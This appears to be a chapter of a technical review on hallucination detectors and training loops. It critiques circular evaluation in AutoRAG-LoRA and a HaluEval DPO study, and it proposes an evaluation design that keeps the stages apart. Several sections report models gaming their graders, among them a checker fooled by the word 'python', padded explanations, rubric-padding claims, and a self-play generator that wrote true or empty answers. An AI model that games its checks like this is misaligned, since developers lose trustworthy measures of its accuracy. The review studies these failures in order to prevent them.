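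## Two loops scored by their own detector: AutoRAG-LoRA and a HaluEval experiment

RLFR used one model, Gemini, to label its training data and grade the result, but the probes that guided training were separate from the grader. Each of the next two systems calculates its final hallucination rate with its own detector. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that explains abnormalities in medical images, uses the term *circular evaluation* for the risk that such a score partly measures how well the model has learned to get high scores from its judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that using a different but related judge carries the same risk if the two share a bias.

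The effect can be large. In an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a language-model judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a similar judge, but only 0.69 against human labels. The gap was much smaller for a detector trained on human labels, which scored 0.71 against the machine labels and 0.66 against the human ones.

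### A flag that starts a training step

In RAG-HAT and HSA-DPO, the detector's findings went into a fixed dataset that the developers used later. *AutoRAG-LoRA* (Dwivedi and Mishra, 2025) describes a tighter loop, in which flagging an answer can trigger training of the model that wrote it. That model, Mistral-7B, answers questions using retrieved documents.

1. A rewriting step turns the user's question into a clearer one. "sunlight cause cancer?" might become "Answer factually: Does sunlight cause cancer?"
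2. A search that combines keywords with similarity of meaning picks ten documents, and Mistral writes an answer.
3. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, reads the answer with the documents and estimates the probability that it contains a hallucination.
4. If the estimate is above 0.7, the system switches on a set of small trainable adapters and updates them. Otherwise it uses Mistral's original weights.

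The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, adapters of the size used here have 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the original, so updating them takes less compute. Leaving out $BA$ restores the old model. Dwivedi and Mishra report that training uses 100 samples and takes less than ten minutes.

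About 70% of the classifier's training data is synthetic. A program takes a supported answer and swaps a name, changes a number (such as 1890 to 1882 in the bridge example) or adds a "not" to reverse the meaning. The rest comes from human-labelled or well-supported answers in datasets such as FEVER and TruthfulQA. Dwivedi and Mishra give no precision or recall for the classifier, although everything else in the loop depends on it.

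### What the loss pulls towards

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.4\,\text{KL}(P_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, P_{\text{ret}}) + 0.6\,\big[\text{KL}(P^{+} \,\|\, P_{\text{ret}}) - \text{KL}(P^{-} \,\|\, P_{\text{ret}})\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the words of a target answer. The others use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the model in training. $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the reference, a frozen Mistral that reads the same documents with the adapters off. $P^{+}$ stands for answers the classifier scored below 0.3, and $P^{-}$ for answers it scored above 0.7. The bracket pulls the clean answers towards the reference and pushes the flagged ones away. If their divergences were 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the bracket would be −0.7 and lower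 the loss by 0.42.

The weakness is the choice of frozen Mistral as the reference. It counts as grounded because it has the documents in its prompt, but the plain retrieval baseline also had them and had the highest hallucination rate in the experiment. Pulling the model towards frozen Mistral can keep it from drifting, but it is hard to see how that would teach it to use documents better than Mistral already does.

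The published drift figures are also puzzling. Dwivedi and Mishra report 0.78 for plain retrieval and 0.42 for the trained system. But plain retrieval uses the same frozen model, so its divergence from the reference should be close to zero, apart from any effect of rewriting the question.

### Results and ablations

The results below are for TruthfulQA. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

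| System | Answers flagged | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 35.4% | 37.5 | 29.3% |
| Adapters only, no detection or KL terms | 26.1% | 56.9 | 41.5% |
| Full system | 18.9% | 64.8 | 54.5% |
| Full system without the KL terms | 27.8% | 60.2 | 45.0% |
| Full system without question rewriting | 31.2% | 58.4 | 39.2% |

The full system cuts the flagged share by 47%, or 16.5 points. Ordinary adapter training accounts for 9.3 of those points, and the system's distinctive parts account for the other 7.2. Removing question rewriting, a step that comes before any detection, raises the flagged share the most, by 12.3 points.

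Both ablated versions did worse than adapters alone. If detection and rewriting each helped, a system that kept them and dropped only the KL terms should have done better than 26.1%. The parts may depend on each other, or the differences may be noise. Dwivedi and Mishra cut each dataset to 100 to 200 test questions. Even with 200, the gap between 26.1% and 18.9% could be due to chance, although the larger gap between plain retrieval and the full system probably isn't.

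No single sample size from 100 to 200 can produce all three of 35.4%, 26.1% and 18.9% after rounding. The percentages could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

### One classifier with four jobs

The same classifier triggers training, sorts answers into good and bad examples, switches the adapters on at test time, and measures the final hallucination rate. If it misses an error, training doesn't correct that error and the final rate doesn't count it.

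The classifier's role at test time can lower the measured rate even if the adapters learn nothing. It needs an answer to judge, so the system presumably writes a first answer without the adapters, and a second one with them only if the classifier flags the first. If the classifier flagged 35.4% of answers at random, it would also flag 35.4% of the second attempts, and the final rate would be 12.5% with no improvement in accuracy. A real classifier would often flag both attempts for the same reason, so the actual effect should be smaller. But plain retrieval got only one attempt, so the comparison favours the full system.

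Dwivedi and Mishra also used TruthfulQA at three stages: to help train the classifier, to choose the weights 0.4 and 0.6, and to run the test. It has only 817 questions, and the paper doesn't explain how they kept the three uses separate or which questions they used to train the adapters. The rise in ROUGE-L from 37.5 to 64.8, which they take as a sign of fluency, could mean that the model had learned the style of TruthfulQA's reference answers.

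GPT-4 made the judgements in the section headed "Human Preference Evaluation", so the section lacks the outside check that human judges might have provided. GPT-4 preferred the full system to the base model in 54.5% of comparisons on 200 questions, which is compatible with no preference. The full system's 67.3% win rate over adapters alone is for comparisons with "hallucinated LoRA responses". If the researchers chose those responses because they contained errors, a high win rate is unsurprising.

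Dwivedi and Mishra also make mistakes in describing earlier work. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to mark whether retrieved passages support what it writes. Dwivedi and Mishra list that paper twice, crediting it once to Shinn and colleagues and once to Bai and colleagues. They also say the method needs no external supervision, although Asai and colleagues trained its critic on labels from GPT-4. These errors don't show that the measurements are wrong, but they make unexplained figures harder to trust.

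### A detector and a generator from the same data

Chundru and Biswas (2026) use a simpler design in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* and are more open about its limits. They used HaluEval, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Each of its 30,000 task examples has a correct response from the original dataset and a false one that ChatGPT was asked to write.

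The detector is DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, fine-tuned on 70% of the examples. Its F1 on held-out HaluEval examples was 0.915. Running it 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the results raised this to 0.931.

Chundru and Biswas then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs, with the correct response as the chosen answer and ChatGPT's false one as the rejected answer. They did not use the detector's flags to make the pairs, so the detector and the trained model are connected only through their shared data and the final scoring.

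On 4,500 held-out prompts, the detector flagged 85.5% of the untrained model's answers and 37.7% of the trained model's, a relative reduction of 56%. Chundru and Biswas call this "a co-evaluation rather than a fully held-out test", because the detector and the preference pairs both come from HaluEval. They don't report having people or another detector check the answers.

### What the detector may have learned

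To find out whether the detector compares responses with their sources, Chundru and Biswas removed the source from the input and tested it again:

| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The detector needs the source for summaries but hardly needs it for question answering. Chundru and Biswas attribute the question-answering result to implausible names and numbers in the false answers, but length may be a simpler explanation. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) found that the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. In the bridge example, the correct answer would be "1890" and the false one something like "The Forth Bridge opened to trains in 1882." ChatGPT's instructions allowed false answers to be only about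 five words longer than the correct ones, but it evidently often wrote more.

In their count, 90% of correct answers and only 5% of false ones were under 25 characters. A rule that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would catch about 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10% of the correct ones. Without using the question, this rule would reach an F1 of about 0.93, close to the trained detector's 0.97.

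Other studies also found surface clues in HaluEval. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) scored its answers by word overlap with the source and got an AUC of 0.82. The false answers overlapped with the source more than the correct ones did, the opposite of what one would expect if overlap measured faithfulness. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 by comparing texts alone, but its method used both the correct and the false answer, so it is weaker evidence about a detector that is given only one.

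Natural errors are much harder to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions but only 0.67 on RAGTruth's natural errors. Length helps to detect errors in ordinary answers, but it is far from reliable. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for length alone on three sets of questions.

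This suggests that the small Qwen model may have learned surface features that the detector associates with correct answers. This is an inference, since Chundru and Biswas don't report the length of Qwen's answers or show how its errors changed. In question answering, the chosen answers were usually a few words long and the rejected ones whole sentences, so DPO strongly favored short answers. A detector that relied on length would flag the correct answer "The Forth Bridge opened to the public in 1890" and pass the wrong answer "1882". The measured hallucination rate could then fall even if the model got no more facts right.

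Question answering can't explain the whole 48-point fall in the overall rate. If it makes up about a third of the test prompts, as it does in HaluEval, even a fall from 100% to zero on that task would lower the overall rate by only about 33 points, so some of the improvement must come from dialogue or summaries. The detector barely used the source in dialogue either, so a similar shortcut could work there. Brevity may also have made some answers more accurate, because a short answer copied from the source is less likely to include invented details.

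The untrained model's rate of 85.5% is also doubtful. When Chundru and Biswas tried the detector on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence, its AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy of 34.9% and F1 of 0.517 match those of a detector that flags all 106 claims. If the detector tends to flag any text that looks unlike HaluEval's correct answers, it may have flagged many of Qwen's original answers for their style. Other kinds of detector often transfer poorly too. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the tested methods based on a model's internals beat chance on unfamiliar datasets.

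### What an independent test would need

Two other systems show how to separate training from scoring. *MedAD-R1* used one medical model for rewards and three models from different families for the final evaluation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trained the reward model for its retrieval system on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to score the results. Two models from one company may still miss the same errors, but the reward model also had 91% agreement with human labels on 100 samples.

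For AutoRAG-LoRA, the test questions should come from a dataset that wasn't used to train the classifier or tune the loss. People who don't know which system wrote each answer should do the grading. Reliably detecting a difference between 26.1% and 18.9% would take about 520 answers from each system. The baseline should also get a second attempt whenever the classifier flags its first, with the adapters left off. To test the trigger, the researchers could train another set of adapters on the same number of randomly chosen answers.

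Chundru and Biswas could run part of their test with little extra work, because HaluEval already has reference answers. For question answering, they could count how often Qwen answered correctly before and after training, regardless of answer length. Testing dialogue and summaries would require human graders or a detector trained on human-labeled natural errors.

A control model could test the length explanation. It would be the same Qwen model, trained on pairs of true answers with the short one chosen and the long one rejected. These pairs contain no information about which facts are correct. If the detector's hallucination rate for this model also fell from 85.5% to around 38%, brevity alone would be enough to produce the published result.

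## What each stage must pass on, and how errors carry over

Each stage of the pipeline works on the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can end up in the model's weights and in the final score.

### From detector to trigger

The detector passes on a flag, and a trigger determines what happens next, such as repairing the answer or saving it for training. The main difficulty is that flags become less reliable as hallucinations become rarer.

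RAG-HAT's detector, for example, had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 80.8% on RAGTruth's test answers. Niu and colleagues found a hallucination in 43.1% of the dataset's answers. At that rate, 431 of 1,000 answers would be faulty, and the detector would catch 348 of them. Given its precision, it would also wrongly flag about 51 of the 569 correct answers, or 8.9%.

If a better model gives faulty answers only 10% of the time and the detector's error rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 answers the detector catches 81 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flags about 80 (8.9%) of the 900 correct ones. About half of its flags are now wrong.

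| Faulty answers per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 431 | 348 | 83 | 51 | 87% |
| 140 | 113 | 27 | 77 | 60% |
| 100 | 81 | 19 | 80 | 50% |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 86 | 22% |

The second row is close to GPT-4's record in RAGTruth, where 406 of its 2,965 answers contained a hallucination. The last is close to the share of outputs that Microsoft's service flagged. (If the test answers contained fewer hallucinations than the dataset as a whole, the true false-alarm rate is lower and precision falls less steeply.)

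The same effect appears between tasks. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the RAG-HAT detector's precision as 92.9% on business overviews and 76.5% on question answering. Its flags on overviews are more reliable mainly because most overviews contain hallucinations. At the dataset's hallucination rates for the two tasks, the detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the correct overviews and 9% of the correct answers.

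When the chain includes training, each successful round lowers the hallucination rate, so false alarms make up a larger share of the detector's flags in the next round.

### Repairing, batching or updating at once

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what triggers a rewrite. The simplest trigger sends every flagged answer to the rewriter. At a 10% hallucination rate, that means rewriting 161 answers, about half of them already correct. This still helps as long as the rewriter is more likely to fix a faulty answer than to spoil a correct one. At a 3% rate, it must be about 3.6 times as likely to fix a faulty answer as to spoil a correct one to break even.

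A second option is to store the flags, check them and train on the confirmed ones in batches. If a second detector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 65 of the 81 correct flags and 7 of the 80 false alarms, which raises precision from 50% to 90%. Losing the other 16 hallucinations doesn't matter much, because a training set needs only good examples. The stricter check would leave a user waiting for an answer worse off, so it makes sense for the detector to pass on a confidence score and for each use to have its own threshold.

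Independent checks are hard to get. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the imperfect graders used in reinforcement learning. One of those studies found that nine leading judge models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Human checks of a sample, or a second detector that uses different evidence, should add more than another judge model would.

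The third option is to update the model as soon as the detector flags an answer, as AutoRAG-LoRA does. This leaves no time to check the flag. At a 10% hallucination rate, about half of the updates would start from a correct answer.

Frequent updates might also make a model forget other skills, though the evidence is indirect. In TruthRL's experiments, the fourth round of iterative DPO undid much of what the first three had gained. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of noisy rewards in which a small Llama model's score on general science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Neither experiment varied the frequency of updates while keeping the data the same, so bad labels or too much training could explain both results. AutoRAG-LoRA limits the risk because its operator can switch the adapters off. Updating in batches leaves time to test each new version before any user sees it.

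### Detectors on new tasks and new models

The calculations above assume fixed error rates, but detectors' performance varies widely between tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives AUCs for five of the detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Tool use |
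|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SEP, a probe that estimates semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Perplexity, how improbable the model's words were | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheck-NLI, comparison of repeated samples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA is excellent on tool use but mediocre on summaries, where no detector reached 0.70 for any of the four models in the main test. With retrieved documents, SEP's score also varied by model, from 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.51 on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the low scores may reflect poor labels, because GPT-4o-mini labelled answers by comparing them with references, which is harder for summaries than for short answers.

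Li and colleagues fitted the trained detectors separately on each dataset, so their results show how hard each task is. A detector moved to another task without refitting will usually do worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* attributes such failures to cues specific to a task or dataset, and finds no clear advantage for elaborate methods over simple linear probes.

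*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. A simple probe can find the direction from the average activations for correct answers to the average for hallucinated ones, and flag new answers that lie far along it. Within one dataset, directions computed from different samples largely agree, but the directions for different datasets are nearly perpendicular, so an answer's position along one barely predicts its position along another. The paper takes this as a sign that the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination.

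The remedy tested there used only 500 labelled examples from the new domain, and it returned a linear probe on Mistral-7B to an average AUC above 0.70. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise recommends new labels and retraining for each domain, so a legal assistant that also handles finance would need two detectors or a way to switch between them. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) looks for a signal that depends less on the subject by measuring how unstable the model becomes when it has to continue the conversation about its answer. This signal transferred well between many of the six datasets, and training on conversational questions often transferred best.

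Results for transfer between models seem to conflict, probably because one experiment changed the model whose activations the detector read, while the other changed only the model that wrote the text. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them to the activations of two others, where their accuracy fell almost to chance. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked well on other models' answers, but these probes still read the activations of the model they were trained on as it processed those answers. Their probes on larger models also did consistently better.

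This suggests keeping the probe and the model it reads together in a chain, and running the new model's text through both. RLFR does this with a frozen copy of Gemma.

### From rewriter to trainer

The rewriter passes on a pair of answers. Even a correctly labelled pair can teach the model little if the model would rarely have written either answer.

For the same relative change in probability, the DPO loss is the same whether an answer was common or rare before training, but the effect on the model's output is very different. Suppose training multiplies the probability of a chosen sentence by 7.4, as in the earlier worked example of DPO. If the model wrote that sentence 10% of the time before, it now writes it 74% of the time. If it wrote the sentence once in a million attempts, it now does so about seven times in a million, which no user will notice. Similarly, halving the probability of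 a rejected answer prevents many errors if the error appeared in one answer out of ten, but none if it never appeared.

The obvious remedy is to have the model write the original answers itself and to change only the faulty words. RAG-HAT changed only the faulty words, but most of its pairs began as answers from other models. Online training automatically uses the model's own answers.

A second danger is that the chosen answer contains a fact that is new to the model. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers, some of which contained such facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the new ones, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer correctly. Stopping training early or leaving out the unfamiliar examples reduced the damage.

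Their experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not apply exactly to preference pairs. EVER's biography of a gymnast can illustrate the mechanism. If a search supplies the gymnast's correct birth date and the trainer rewards the model for stating it, the model may learn to give exact dates for obscure people. It would then have to invent a date for the next gymnast, because it can't look one up.

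This problem is much smaller when the fact is in the prompt. In the Forth Bridge example, the passage gives 1890, so the model learns to read the passage more carefully. Without a passage, the right choice depends on whether the model has the fact stored. Kim and colleagues classified errors with a test that used about ten rewordings, and the same test could show whether it does. If one of the rewordings produces 1890, the chosen answer can include the year. If none does, a chosen answer that omits the year or expresses doubt is safer. The rewriter should therefore pass on its evidence and the source of that evidence along with the corrected text.

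### From trainer back to detector

After training, the model makes different errors, and a detector fitted to the old ones may miss them. RLFR's monitor still worked well after training, but other checkers did worse. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In another study, models were rewarded for matching their own majority vote. The accuracy of that reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in roughly 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

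*Hallucination Self-Play* trains a detector against a generator that writes progressively harder errors for training. Both start from the same base model. The generator is not meant for answering questions.

1. The detector learns the basics from labelled RAGTruth answers.
2. The generator reads a question with its documents and writes an answer that the documents don't support.
3. The detector judges that answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the error. If the detector misses it every time, the reward is zero, because the error is too hard to learn from.
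4. The generator then stays fixed and writes a new set of errors. The detector trains on these, mixed with faithful answers from the base model, and gets a reward for each correct verdict.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved detector.

The generator's reward for an error is 0.7 if the detector catches it in three of ten attempts, and 0 if the detector catches it every time.

Without a check, the generator could get a high reward by writing a true answer. The detector would seldom call it a hallucination, so it would be scored as an error that is very hard to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the answer omits the known correct answer or introduces a name that appears in neither the question nor the documents. When they removed this check, the generator's average reward reached 1.0, and none of the ten answers they inspected was hallucinated. With all the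 checks in place, nine of ten were. (A reward of 1.0 is hard to reconcile with the published formula, which allows at most 0.9 for ten attempts.) The generator also learned to refuse or write empty answers, so Yang and colleagues now deduct a point for either.

The results below are F1 scores on RAGTruth, averaged over its three tasks. "With reasoning" means the detector writes its reasoning along with its verdict.

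| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning, imitation only | 67.4 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning on RAGTruth labels | 70.1 |
| The same, after self-play round 1 | 72.9 |
| After round 2 | 73.8 |
| After round 3 | 74.3 |
| RAG-HAT's detector, without reasoning | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning, human labels only | 78.9 |
| The same, after one round of self-play | 80.5 |

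Self-play raised the reasoning detector's score by 4.2 points over three rounds, which brought a small model level with GPT-4o. Recall rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. The detector without reasoning was still clearly better, as in the RAG-HAT experiments. All of these scores are for errors that models made naturally and people labelled, so training on artificial errors did improve detection of natural ones.

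The ablation is the most relevant to a chained pipeline. For it, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on 11 detection tasks, once with an improving generator and once with a fixed one, and gave both detectors the same amount of training.

| Training of the detector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving generator | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 83.3 | 73.6 |

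Both runs started from 82.5. In the first round, the fixed generator worked nearly as well as the improving one, but after the second, the detector trained with it scored almost 9 points below where it started. Yang and colleagues conclude that the later gains come from the generator's improvement and not from additional training. The score probably fell because the detector overfitted to errors it could already detect, though the table appears to come from a single run of each kind.

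For a chain, this is a warning against repeatedly retraining a detector on the same errors. It doesn't show that self-play would keep a detector current, because the generator isn't the model the chain corrects, and the two may come to make different errors. Yang and colleagues also don't use the improved detector to train another model. The most direct remedy would be to retrain the detector on new, labelled answers from the corrected model, with generated errors as a supplement.

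### Between trainer and scorer

In online training, the scorer's mistakes shape the next version of the model. Gupta and Joshi distinguish between random mistakes and those that a model can learn to trigger. For random ones, a simple formula gives the strength of the remaining learning signal:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here $\rho^{+}$ is the share of faulty answers that the scorer accepts, and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If RAG-HAT's detector supplied the reward, it would accept 19.2% of faulty answers and reject 8.9% of correct ones, so $J$ would be about 0.72. The model would learn more slowly than with a perfect scorer, but training would still favor correct answers. If $J$ were zero, the reward would carry no information, and if $J$ were negative, training would favor faulty answers.

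The hallucination rate doesn't appear in this formula. When hallucinations are rare, half of a detector's flags can be wrong without any change in $J$, because the reward depends on comparing answers to the same prompt. Rarity does slow training, though, because more groups will contain only correct answers, which leave the model nothing to learn from.

Mistakes that a model can trigger are much more harmful. In one of the reviewed studies, a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". After training with this checker, the model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

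### Weak graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers but played no part in the training.

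The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and counted how many of those credits the whole panel rejected. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, gave very different results:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
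| Wrong share of new credits, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench, an outside medical test | 0.293, then falling | 0.316, at the end of training |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, roughly two of every three new credits were wrong. The reward kept rising, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. DPO's fixed pairs give a model less chance to find a judge's weaknesses, but F-DPO's figures still deserve some extra caution because they also rely on GPT-4o-mini.

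The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. If a criterion required the bridge's opening year and its engineers, for example, an answer with just the year might pass. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related point.

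Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve everything. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that compared whole answers without the criteria still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria gave credit for including something, so adding claims could raise the reward even if some were false. A similar gap in the reward led to the answers full of irrelevant facts that Meta's team found.

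Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model answer with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In all four runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own reward did not show that anything was wrong.

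### Lenient graders and a test before training

Even a panel of strong models can be wrong, so Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* in which a program can compute the true score. In this task, a 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The program works out exactly which of ten possible reasons, such as the user's role, mattered.

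One of their graders was lenient because it checked whether the reasons in the explanation were enough to justify the decision but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. Training against it raised the measured score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case giving eight reasons when three were enough. Training against the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

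A grader that looked only at the final decision failed differently. It gave almost every answer full marks right away, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A language-model judge did no measurable harm in this task, probably because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

The lenient grader lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the drop varied and exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The task is also narrow, and factual answers don't have an exact score.

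The most useful result for a chain comes from a test that Arunkumar and colleagues ran on each grader before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and counted how often the grader preferred the worse of two. The lenient grader did so 21% of the time, and the grader that checked only decisions did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also recorded whether each grader scored answers too high or too low on average. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted how training would go wrong.

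A developer could test a hallucination scorer the same way. The scorer should rate "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" above the same sentence with 1882, and above a page of true remarks about other bridges. It should also rate a true sentence above a needless retraction.

Occasional access to a trustworthy grader gives limited help. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, using a perfect checker at every tenth step allowed only slow progress in a run that had otherwise stalled. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that exploited a loophole in the ordinary checker. Finding such a loophole before training takes less work than correcting for it during training.

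### A design that keeps the stages apart

The remedies above fit together into one chain, although nobody has tested this exact combination. Its main rule is that a step and the check on that step should not share a model or a set of questions.

| Job | Questions | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the detector | Set A | A small model, with labels from people |
| Making preference pairs | Set B | The model being corrected, and a rewriter from a second model family |
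| Deciding when to stop | Set C | People grading a sample, and a judge from a third family |
| Final score | Set D | People who don't know which system wrote each answer, and a judge with no earlier role |

1. **Measure the starting point.** Have the model answer the questions in Set A and ask people to mark the hallucinations, including those in answers that look fine. A random sample of 500 answers with a 10% hallucination rate contains only about 50 faulty ones, so the measured recall could be off by about 11 points either way. Labelling more of the answers that a first detector finds suspicious helps with training, but the test sample should stay random.

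2. **Train the detector and set two thresholds.** One is for repairing answers while users wait, and the other, stricter one is for training. Each flag should include the location of the error, the reason, the evidence and a confidence score.

3. **Collect the model's own errors.** Let the current model answer the questions in Set B, and run the detector on the answers. Check each flag against the documents or a fresh search before it goes any further, and discard doubtful ones.

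4. **Repair as little as possible.** The rewriter should change only the faulty words and be free to return an answer unchanged. Where the fact is neither in the prompt nor apparently in the model's memory, it should remove the claim or express doubt.

5. **Add pairs that protect true statements.** Include deleted-sentence pairs, as RAG-HAT did. Pairs in which the chosen answer defends a wrongly flagged claim could discourage needless retractions, which RLFR's reward did not.

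6. **Test the scorer.** Before training, show it pairs of known quality, with padding, vague answers and empty ones among them. If it often prefers the worse answer, change the scorer or the criteria first.

7. **Train in batches.** Keep the previous version of the model, and compare the new one with it on Set C. Count false claims, supported claims and refusals separately, and include a test of general ability. If the training score rises while the human grades stay level, stop. In online training, the scorer that gives the reward should be different from the judge used here.

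8. **Check the detector again.** Label a new random sample of the trained model's answers and recalculate precision and recall. If either has fallen too far, retrain the detector on these new errors together with some of the old ones, and only then collect another batch of pairs.

9. **Score the finished system once on Set D.** Test the trained model with run-time repair on and off, and give the untrained model the same repair. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the scorer's rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at the start and at the end of training, measured on the model's own output. Readers can then judge how much of a lower hallucination rate could come from a scorer that had stopped noticing the errors.
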